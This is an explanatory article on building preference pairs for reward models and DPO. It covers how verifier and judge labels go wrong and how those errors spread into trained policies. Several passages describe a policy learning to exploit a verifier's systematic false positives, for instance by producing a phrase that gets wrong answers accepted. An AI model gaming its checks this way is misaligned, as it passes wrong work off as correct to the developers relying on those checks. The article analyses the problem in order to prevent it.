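# Preference pairs from ranked samples: verifier labels, judge labels, and how their errors reach reward models and policies

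## Preference pairs, reward models and label errors

A preference pair is a prompt and two responses to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers use these pairs in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, to make responses like the chosen one more likely and responses like the rejected one less likely. In early work, people compared the responses and labeled them. Most popular datasets are now synthetic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a strong language model rates other models' responses and the ratings determine which response is chosen. For mathematics and code, a program can label the responses by checking their answers. Both methods get some labels wrong, and the mislabeled pairs are used in training along with the rest.

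### From one prompt to a trained policy

A developer gives the policy, which is the language model under training, the same arithmetic problem four times: "A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 of the rolls. How many are left?" The right answer is 18. The four responses differ because the policy picks each next word partly at random. N is the number of responses per prompt, here 4.

| Response | Text | Final answer | Method |
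|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 18. The answer is 18. | right | sound |
| 2 | The baker starts with 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. Taking away the 30 sold leaves 28. The answer is 28. | wrong | sound until the subtraction |
| 3 | 30 − 12 = 18. The answer is 18. | right | unsound |
| 4 | Eighteen rolls are left. | right | not shown |

The ranker is whatever puts the four responses in order. It can be a verifier, which checks a response against a reference answer, a test suite or a formal rule, or a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares responses without a decisive test. It can also be an existing reward model (explained below). Suppose the verifier here compares the number after the phrase "The answer is" with 18. It accepts responses 1 and 3, and rejects response 2 for the wrong number and response 4 because the phrase is missing. Pass-or-fail verdicts leave ties,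 so the developer uses a judge to break them. The judge puts response 1 above response 3 and response 4 above response 2, which makes the ranking 1, 3, 4, 2. The developer keeps the top and bottom responses as one preference pair, with response 1 chosen and response 2 rejected.

Training on this pair raises the probability of response 1 relative to response 2. One pair has little effect, but training on pairs from many thousands of prompts raises the probability of whatever the chosen responses share and the rejected ones lack, including correct subtraction. If training goes well, the policy makes fewer mistakes on problems that were never in the data.

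### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is a model fitted to preference pairs that gives each response a score. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number. The link between scores and labels comes from Bradley and Terry, who published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and it wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form in current use:

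P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88 per cent chance, and a lead of 4 gives it a 98 per cent chance.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the observed labels come out as probable as possible. For one pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

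loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training minimises the average over the dataset. If the reward model scores response 1 two points above response 2, the loss is 0.13. With level scores it is 0.69, and with response 1 two points below it is 2.13. The push on the scores follows the same pattern: it is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label, which is 0.12 in the good case and 0.88 in the bad one. Pairs that contradict the model's present scores therefore move it most, and the arithmetic is the same whether the fault lies in the scores or in the label.

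Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data can determine their absolute level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for language models, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, a score of 3 on the baker's problem and 1 on a geometry problem does not show that the first response is better. More generally, *ResponseRank* (2025) states that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. The classical theory of the model, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces back to Bradley and Terry, deals with a fixed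 set of players who meet repeatedly. It does not apply directly to a single network that must score every possible prompt and response.

Verifier labels fit the Bradley-Terry model a little awkwardly. The model treats a label as a noisy sign of underlying strength, so the weaker answer sometimes wins, but less often as the gap in strength widens. With a perfect verifier, the correct answer always wins (18 beats 28 every time), and the loss keeps falling as the two scores move further apart, without limit. Such pairs can still be used for training, and Lambert counts a reward model trained on correct and incorrect answers as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But the size of the score gap then depends on how easily the network tells the two answers apart and on when training stops (usually after one pass over the data), so it is a poor measure of how much better one answer is.

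### Three uses of a ranking

The older route uses a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is the average score minus a penalty equal to a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A reward model can also be used without training the policy further. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. With scores of 1.9, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 for the four responses about the rolls, the user sees response 1. A scoring error matters here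 only if it changes which response scores highest.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same penalised objective, whose best possible policy has a known form: take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for r gives the score as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses differences, the prompt term cancels, and the loss for a pair becomes

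loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Before training, the two models assign the same probability to each response, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of response 1 and halves that of response 2, with β at 0.1, the difference inside σ is 0.14 and the loss is 0.63. As with a reward model, a pair has more weight when the policy's implied scores contradict the pair's label. The loss can also fall when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert notes that this often happens.

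A developer who has a verifier can train a policy without preference pairs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The policy answers each question several times, the optimiser updates it towards the answers that passed, and the cycle repeats over the same questions. In Lambert's example, the model sums prime numbers and puts its answer in a marked box, and a simple pattern match extracts the answer regardless of how the model reached it. Under that rule, response 3 gets the full reward even though it reached 18 by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) study verifier errors in this setting, but their findings carry over to pairs only with care. A single wrong verdict gives a response the wrong reward, whereas a pass-or-fail verifier reverses a pair only if it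 both accepts the wrong response and rejects the right one.

### How a label can be bad

An inverted pair is one whose rejected response is actually the better one. For example, a judge that favors full explanations, ranking the four responses on its own, might well have put response 2, which is tidy but wrong, above the correct but bare response 4. Training on that pair would push the policy towards the wrong answer, 28. The label error rate, written ε, is the probability that a pair's label reverses the true preference. At ε = 0.1, one label in ten is reversed on average.

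An uninformative pair is one whose two responses are equally good on the property that the label is about. If that property is a right final answer, response 1 over response 4 is uninformative, because both give eighteen and the verifier preferred response 1 only because response 4 lacks a phrase. Such a pair can't count as inverted, since it has no true order to reverse. Whether it does harm depends on how the ranker broke the tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people without a tie option pick either response with equal probability. Such labels correctly pull the two scores together, although the paper argues that leaving out the tie option still distorts the fitted model's measure of preference strength. A ranker that breaks every tie by the same feature does more harm, because thousands of pairs like response 1 over response 4 would train the policy to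 write "The answer is" without teaching it any arithmetic.

In practice, the line between inverted and uninformative pairs is blurred. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) drew it by preference strength, treating the tenth of its data with the weakest measured preference as mostly mislabelled, and a band somewhat above that as pairs whose responses hardly differ. A pair can still be informative when both answers are wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the rejected one, not correct in an absolute sense. If the label is about method, a response that sets up the right subtraction but miscalculates is better than one that adds 4 to 12.

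A label can accurately record one property and still favor the wrong response on the property the developer cares about. Preferring response 3 to response 2 is correct if only the final answer counts. But response 3 subtracts one tray from the rolls sold and reaches 18 by luck, while response 2 sets the problem up properly and fails at the last step. A developer who wants sound reasoning would prefer response 2, and an audit against the answer key will never find the problem because the label matches the key. Whether the label is an error depends on the stated aim. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes the reward the developer intends from the reward the verifier emits, and takes the intended reward to be, in most cases, the correctness of the final answer, so the label is correct under that definition.

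### Random and systematic error

A verifier's overall error rates are f+, the share of wrong responses it accepts, and f−, the share of correct responses it rejects. These rates don't show which responses the verifier misjudges. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if it is independent of the prompt and the response, given whether the response is actually correct, and systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

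Two verifiers can both have an f− of 10 per cent but differ in whether the policy can learn to avoid their errors. One runs on an overloaded server and loses one right answer in ten, regardless of content. The other rejects every answer written in words, and one right answer in ten happens to be in words. The policy can't avoid the first verifier's errors, but it can learn to write digits, which reduces the second verifier's f− to zero without any change to the verifier. Training can also raise f+ if some phrase gets wrong answers accepted and the policy learns to use it. *Checking the Checkers* calls a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Because aggregate rates don't show whether the policy can learn to avoid or exploit a verifier's errors, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls for descriptions that go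 beyond them.

Both kinds of error can be random even if f+ is far larger than f−, because the definition holds the truth fixed. But a server that loses long answers more often than short ones causes systematic error.

The same division holds for the labels on pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contrasts random flips with flips concentrated along a feature unrelated to the true preference. A judge that always favours the longer response produces the second kind. It is wrong whenever the better response is shorter, so its error rate depends on how length and quality are correlated in the sample. Random flips can still be concentrated on close pairs, because closeness is a matter of true quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, 38 per cent of labels favour the weaker response when the quality gap is 0.5. The model does not allow for an error rate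 that stays constant as the gap widens.

### Error and disagreement

So far every definition has assumed that a true label exists. The final answer to the baker's problem has one, but many prompts do not, and Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that the two situations must be kept separate. An annotator who misclicks or misreads the instructions makes an error, because the label has no valid reason behind it. Two annotators who read the instructions carefully may still choose differently because one values brevity and the other detail, which is called human label variation. Clearer guidelines reduce errors but do not reduce this variation.

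*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements between annotators in two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Preferences diverged on about 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref example, annotators split over a 356-word and a 53-word response to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. In samples that the researchers sorted by hand, factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. A disagreement could have several causes, including mistakes in the responses, so error is not necessarily confined to the remaining quarter.

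Telling the two apart in a given dataset is still hard. *VariErr NLI* (2024) reported that the field had neither a theory nor a workable procedure for it. A year later, Xu and colleagues still called reliable separation a challenge, citing *VariErr NLI* for the finding that annotators' written reasons help but do not fully resolve the problem. Some patterns do suggest one explanation over the other. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzed the same VariErr data, in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, and traced the disagreement largely to stable tendencies of individual annotators, a pattern that careless mistakes would not show.

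The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish shared indifference from strong disagreement. If four annotators all see a tie but have to choose, they yield a win rate of about one half and a fitted score difference near zero, as do four annotators who split two against two, each with conviction.

The label error rate ε therefore has a clear meaning for a verifier with a sound answer key, but a less clear one for a judge on open-ended prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that developers commonly settle split votes by majority. A judge that sides with a well-reasoned minority then counts as wrong, so ε includes differences of taste as well as mistakes.

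## Sampling several responses under fixed settings

The developer produced the four responses about the rolls by running one policy four times with the same checkpoint (the policy's saved weights at one moment in training), prompt template, temperature, top-p value, length limit and N. Temperature, T, controls how random each word choice is. The sampler raises every candidate word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, such as 0.9.

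With these settings fixed, the N responses are independent draws from one distribution. Before ranking, each is equally likely to become the chosen response, so a difference in label can't come from a difference in settings. If the template asked for the phrase "The answer is" in only two of the four runs, the verifier would accept more responses from those two, and a model trained on the pairs would learn the phrase along with the arithmetic.

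Fixed settings don't remove the ranker's own bias, such as a judge's preference for length, because one policy writes both long and short responses.

### One writer or two

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts common preference datasets into three types. In the first, one model writes both responses and a reward model labels them. In the second, two different models write one response each and a reward model labels them. In the third, the stronger model's response is always the chosen one. Huang and Goyal built all three types from the same 60,000 prompts, using Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B as outside writers, and trained two small Llama models on them with DPO. The table gives the average differences within a pair, measured for Llama 2, and each policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its responses with GPT-4's. Before training, the win rates were 12.6 per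 cent for Llama 2 and 14.2 per cent for Llama 3.2.

| Writers and label | Edit distance (tokens) | Log-probability difference | Score gap | Llama 2 win rate | Llama 3.2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy itself, reward model labels | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma only, reward model labels | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral only, reward model labels | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
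| Gemma and Mistral, reward model labels | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last two rows contain the same texts and differ only in their labels. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in roughly 70 per cent of pairs, so always labelling Gemma's response as preferred reversed about three in ten of the reward model's labels and halved the average score gap. Llama 3.2 was worse after training than before. Gemma's responses also had consistent differences in style, such as more emojis, and the trained policies learned these habits.

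Huang and Goyal combine the three measurements into one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = (σ(score gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The measure is high when two responses differ a lot in score but little in wording. Across the trained models, its correlation with the gain in win rate was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the single-writer datasets use the best and worst of five responses, while the two-writer datasets start from one response per model. When Huang and Goyal instead picked the pair with the highest DCRM from several responses by each writer, the two-writer win rates rose to 16.8 for Llama 2 and 24.5 for Llama 3.2. The same selection on the policy's own responses gave 22.4 and 24.8, so mixing sources still put Llama 2 at a disadvantage but made little difference for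 Llama 3.2.

### Shortcuts in mixed-source pairs

A reward model trained on labels that follow the writer can score well by recognising the writer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single irrelevant feature does this. Say that headings appear in a share a of the chosen model's responses and a share b of the rejected model's. A rule that picks the response with headings, and tosses a coin when both or neither have them, is right with probability

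a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b)

With a at 0.7 and b at 0.2, the rule recovers 75 per cent of the labels without assessing quality. If b is larger, the opposite rule works equally well. Adding pairs from the same two models doesn't lower this figure. If one model uses more headings in mathematics and the other uses more in conversation, the gaps cancel over the whole dataset, but a network that can distinguish the subjects can still use both gaps. When one model writes both responses, a equals b and the rule is right half the time, unless the ranker favours headings.

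The shortcuts are strong in real data. Curci and colleagues found that the chosen response was longer in 82 per cent of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, 87 per cent of pairs from two sizes of Gemma 2, and 55 per cent of pairs in a dataset with many writers and a judge. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length gap, yet a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, could separate chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. It had an AUROC of 0.83, which is the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one. For a more extreme pair of models, the AUROC was 1.00.

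Training on the judged dataset raised a small OLMo 2 policy's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on pairs from two fixed writers lowered it by 0.1. The policies also learned to order the fixed-writer pairs far more accurately than the judged pairs, which is consistent with their learning style. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain. When they drew the writers from a pool of nine models, still without a judge, three of four policies scored above the fixed-pair average but well below the scores from the judged data.

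### Delta learning

There is a serious case for labelling responses by which model wrote them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could write better ones itself. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, then trained an 8B policy on the pairs with DPO. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which were built from much stronger models' responses and GPT-4o's ratings, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 per cent of the size-based labels, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o produced a similar average, 62.9.

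Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the benefit of a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses levelled off at about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The policy got worse when the 72B model's responses were preferred over those of the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good behaviour less likely, since even the rejected responses were much better than the policy's own.

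*Olmo 3* (2025) applied the method to the reasoning models of the open Olmo 3 family, pairing responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. Training the policy further to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses had made it worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the larger reasoning model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7. The developers chose size labels partly because few open models wrote out long reasoning, which left too small a pool for a judge to rank. For their non-reasoning model, they added judge-labelled pairs and found that the two kinds of pairs complemented each other.

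*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with answer keys. The keys could order only 17.6 to 23.6 per cent of pairs, and in most of the others both answers were wrong. Among the pairs the keys could order, the larger model was right in 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of those from agentic tasks but only about 66 per cent of those from reasoning tasks, so about a third of the checkable reasoning labels were inverted.

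Geng et al. and Curci et al. reached opposite conclusions about size labels. They used different policies, writers and prompts, and neither set of experiments isolates which difference explains the disagreement. Size labels seem reasonable when no good ranker is available, but they are a poor choice for a developer who wants to know which property a model is learning from the pairs.

### Which prompts yield a pair

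With a verifier, a prompt gives a right-over-wrong pair only if its N responses include at least one of each. Let p be the probability that a single response to the prompt is right. The draws are independent, so all N are right with probability p^N and all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Those two outcomes exclude each other, which leaves

P(at least one right and one wrong) = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

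| p | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.8% | 14.9% | 72.6% |
| 0.2 | 58.9% | 83.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 34.4% | 57.0% | 99.9% |

Most very hard and very easy prompts drop out. At N = 4 the developer loses 92 per cent of prompts with p at 0.02 and 66 per cent of those with p at 0.9, so the dataset over-represents prompts of medium difficulty for this policy. A larger N keeps more of the hard prompts, but each has few right answers. Sixty-four responses at p = 0.02 contain 1.3 right answers on average, so a single wrongly accepted response can easily become the chosen one.

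The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Putting the average accuracy into it overstates the yield of mixed prompts whenever prompts differ in difficulty. For example, a policy that always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half has an average accuracy of 0.5 but yields no mixed prompts for any N.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied this filter to a public mathematics collection with two to four responses per problem, keeping only problems with both a verified right and a verified wrong answer. To test how much the right-over-wrong contrast matters, they also built four datasets from one model's responses to the same 3,500 problems: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. An 8B policy that began at about 71.1 per cent on mathematics reached 73.0 with right over wrong, the best of the four, and 71.9 with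 wrong over wrong, the worst. Pairs with equal outcomes can evidently carry some information about method. But every one of these problems had produced both outcomes, so the result doesn't show that the prompts the filter removed would have been useful.

Reward-model scores rarely tie exactly, so fewer prompts drop out. *BEACON* (2025) compares two ways of building pairs from such scores. One always draws 16 responses per prompt, while the other starts with three and draws more as needed, up to 16. Both still discard a prompt if all its responses get the same score.

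### Temperature and the length limit

At a low temperature the policy writes nearly the same response each time, so the ranker has to order near-copies and its choice depends on trivial differences or noise. If the two responses are identical, the DPO loss stays at 0.69 and the model learns nothing from the pair. If they share an opening and then diverge, the opening cancels out of the loss and the whole update comes from the part after the split, even if the difference there is unimportant. When Huang and Goyal dropped the score gap from their formula and picked pairs only for closeness, Llama 2's win rate reached 14.8 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for the full formula.

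*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) varied the sampling temperature while training Gemma2-2b and Mistral-7B with three rounds of DPO. Below a threshold that differed between the models, repeated responses were largely identical and unusable as pairs. For Gemma, lowering the temperature helped down to about 0.9, because the rejected responses became harder to tell from the chosen ones. Below that, the two became indistinguishable and training suffered.

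A high temperature makes responses vary more in quality, partly because it damages some of them. If each word has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a serious mistake, a 300-word response has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one. The ranker may be right to reject such a response, but the pair mostly teaches the policy to avoid garbled text that it would rarely write at its normal temperature. Top-p sampling limits the damage by removing the least likely words. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model continued Shakespeare's sonnets with top-p at 0.9, over 20 random seeds per temperature. Overlap with the real text was lowest at a temperature of 0.5, where the model repeated itself, peaked near 1.5, and became less stable at 2.0. That test measured the quality of single texts, so it doesn't show which temperature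 is best for making pairs.

A common choice is to sample five responses at a temperature of 0.8. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these settings to sample from the policy. Curci and colleagues could use a temperature as low as 0.2 because their two responses came from different models and would have differed anyway.

The length limit can cause the verifier to label a correct solution as wrong. Suppose the policy would solve a problem 60 per cent of the time, but a fifth of its correct solutions run past the limit. The verifier finds no final answer in those and rejects them, so the measured p is 0.48 and f− is 20 per cent, with all the errors among long responses. Pairing a short correct answer with a truncated one then trains the policy to be brief, even on problems that need many steps. Curci and colleagues discarded truncated responses.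 This removes the false labels but also leaves fewer long solutions, which hard problems are more likely to need.

### On-policy samples and how they age

A response is on-policy if the current policy wrote it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or an earlier checkpoint. On-policy pairs contain mistakes the policy makes and alternatives it can produce. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how typical a response is of a policy by comparing the probability of each of its tokens with the average probability of the tokens the policy would pick. On-policy responses usually scored above 0.9 and off-policy ones below 0.6.

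A model sometimes learns more from another model's responses than from its own, even though they are less typical of what it writes. In the table above, Llama 3.2 learned slightly more from Gemma's responses. Wang and colleagues found that a lightly tuned Mistral model did better when trained on pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than on its own pairs. Off-policy pairs did worse for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had already had extensive post-training. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues have the stronger model write the first two to eight tokens of each response and the policy write the rest. Both responses in a pair still come from the same procedure, so the label can't be inferred from their source.

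The choice of writer also affects what DPO converges to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the solution is independent of the sampling distribution only if the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise no set of scores fits every comparison, and even with unlimited data DPO converges to a compromise that favours the most frequently sampled pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal, and uses this to argue for sampling new responses during training.

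Stored samples start to become outdated with the first update to the policy. A prompt with p = 0.2 gives a mixed set of eight responses 83 per cent of the time. If training raises p to 0.99, a fresh set would be mixed only 8 per cent of the time, and the stored pair corrects a mistake that the policy hardly makes any more. Meanwhile, the policy may now be able to solve a prompt that dropped out at p = 0.02. The sampling settings can become outdated too. If the policy now concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, the old temperature gives more near-copies, and if its responses have grown longer, the old length limit cuts off more of them. In the DPO experiments of *BEACON*, the policy therefore generates new responses at every iteration. Settings need to stay fixed within each round so that both responses in a pair come from the same source, but a developer can change them between rounds.

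## Labels from verifiers

A verifier's mistakes depend on the standard it checks against and on the steps between the response and the verdict.

### From response to verdict

An answer checker extracts the final answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference. It usually finds the answer by looking for a marked box or a set phrase. Normalising removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or different typesetting of a fraction. The comparison can be character by character, numerical within a tolerance, or algebraic. Response 4 to the baker's problem fails at extraction, so the checker never compares "eighteen" with 18.

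Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four configurations of mathematics checkers on 4,990 reference answers rewritten without changing their meaning. Any rejection is therefore a false negative, and no manual check is needed. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures, so a full stop after the answer could be enough for a rejection. These figures don't estimate f−, because a policy doesn't write all the variants equally often.

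One of the four checkers allowed a numerical error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. Xin found that it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The same checker crashed or timed out on about 13 per cent of the rewrites. If a developer counts these failures as rejections, those correct answers become false negatives. Discarding the responses avoids this but loses some data.

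For code, the verifier extracts the program, runs it on each test's input and compares the output with the expected one. A program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and the extended version MBPP+ adds about 105 more per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that these false passes repeat, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests each time the policy writes it. Correct programs can also fail, for example when a test expects the wrong output or the test machine lacks a software package.

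A proof checker can label responses without an answer key. The policy writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. A faulty proof has almost no chance of passing, but *Checking the Checkers* notes that Lean only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. If the statement has contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, so a worthless proof can pass. If the statement is unprovable, all N responses fail and the prompt yields no pair. *Checking the Checkers* summarises an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), which reported 4,833 findings, including statements with each of these faults.

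### Pass-or-fail and graded verdicts

With pass-or-fail verdicts, the simplest way to form a pair is to pick one passing response at random as "chosen" and one failing response at random as "rejected". Unit tests can also score a program by the share of tests it passes, which can rank two programs that each fail at least one test.

Small differences in the share of tests passed are weak evidence that one program is better than another. A program that would pass half of all possible tests passes between 4 and 12 of 16 randomly chosen tests about 98 per cent of the time, so a program with nine passes isn't clearly better than one with seven. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept a pair only if the chosen program passed more than 80 per cent of the tests and led the rejected one by more than 40 percentage points. With ten tests, nine passes against four qualifies, but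 nine against six doesn't because the gap is only 30 points. The paper also required the rejected program to pass at least one test, since many programs with no passes had failed because of a small syntax error or a missing package.

*CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule, in which the chosen program passes every test and the rejected one fails at least one. The paper compared this rule with a variant that also counted programs as correct if they passed more than 70 per cent of the tests. Policies trained with the resulting reward models averaged 38.6 per cent on four coding benchmarks under the strict rule and 37.9 under the variant. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to hidden bugs in programs that pass most tests. But the result is weak support for the strict rule, because the variant did better on two of the four benchmarks, both built from programming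 contests, and its average was lower only because it trailed by almost five points on MBPP.

Whether the strict rule or the 80 per cent threshold is better probably depends on how reliable the tests are. If each of 16 tests has an independent 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the strict rule rejects a correct program on 15 per cent of tasks. The 80 per cent threshold tolerates three faulty tests out of 16. This looser threshold is easier to justify for Zeng and colleagues, who used tests written by a language model, than for Zhu and colleagues, who used verified tests.

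### What a random pair contains

The error rates of the verdicts don't directly give the error rate of the pairs. The figures in this example are arithmetic from assumed rates and not measurements. Let p be the policy's true success rate on a prompt, and assume that the verifier's errors are random and independent across responses. An accepted response is right with probability

p(1 − f−) / [p(1 − f−) + (1 − p)f+]

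and a rejected response is right with probability

p·f− / [p·f− + (1 − p)(1 − f+)]

If p = 0.2, f+ = 0.05 and f− = 0.10, then 200 of 1,000 responses are right and 800 are wrong. The verifier accepts 180 right responses and 40 wrong ones, and rejects 20 right and 760 wrong. If we pair a random accepted response with a random rejected one, the probability that the accepted response is right and the rejected one is wrong is (180/220) × (760/780), or about 80 per cent. The probabilities of the other combinations are calculated the same way.

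| p | f+ | f− | Right over wrong | Both wrong | Both right | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 79.7% | 17.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 69.4% | 1.0% | 29.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 71.4% | 0% | 28.6% | 0% |

Inverted pairs are rare because they need a false positive and a false negative in the same pair. A single error gives a pair with two wrong answers or two right ones, which is uninformative about correctness. The ratio of inverted to correctly ordered pairs is f+f− / [(1 − f+)(1 − f−)]. This ratio does not depend on p, so with the error rates here there is one inverted pair for every 171 correctly ordered ones at any difficulty. If ε counts only pairs that have a true order, it is 0.6 per cent.

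The share of uninformative pairs depends heavily on prompt difficulty. On hard prompts, right answers are so scarce that even a small f+ fills the accepted pool with wrong ones. At p = 0.02, about 73 per cent of pairs have two wrong answers. On easy prompts, wrong answers are scarce, so false negatives make up much of the rejected pool. At p = 0.8, about 29 per cent of pairs have two right answers, even if the verifier never accepts a wrong one. Reducing f+ therefore helps more when most prompts are hard, and reducing f− helps more when most are easy.

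Sampling more responses doesn't change these proportions for a given prompt, but it lets more of the difficult prompts produce pairs. When the policy never solves a prompt, the verifier still accepts at least one response in 96 per cent of sets of 64, compared with 34 per cent of sets of eight, and every resulting pair has two wrong answers. When the policy always solves a prompt, the verifier still rejects at least one response in 57 per cent of sets of eight, and every resulting pair has two right answers. Keeping only prompts with both accepted and rejected responses therefore doesn't ensure that each prompt has both right and wrong answers.

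### Errors that cluster by prompt

The calculation assumes that f+ and f− are the same for every prompt and that one wrong verdict doesn't make another more likely. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for such dependence in 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems. (GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.) The correlation of failures within a group was 0.53, where 0 means no dependence and 1 means that all eight responses always share the same outcome. With that correlation, eight responses give about as much information about failures as 1.7 independent ones.

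That figure is weak evidence about verifier errors. Xin computed it from rule-checker verdicts against the reference answers, without human labels, and cautions that shared difficulty may explain part of it. Even with a perfect verifier, a hard prompt produces eight failures and an easy one none. The worked example fixes p for each prompt, so shared difficulty alone wouldn't invalidate the example. The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for those with square roots. All responses to a prompt tend to have the same form, so a checker that can't read that form could fail on all of them. But answers with square roots may belong to harder problems.

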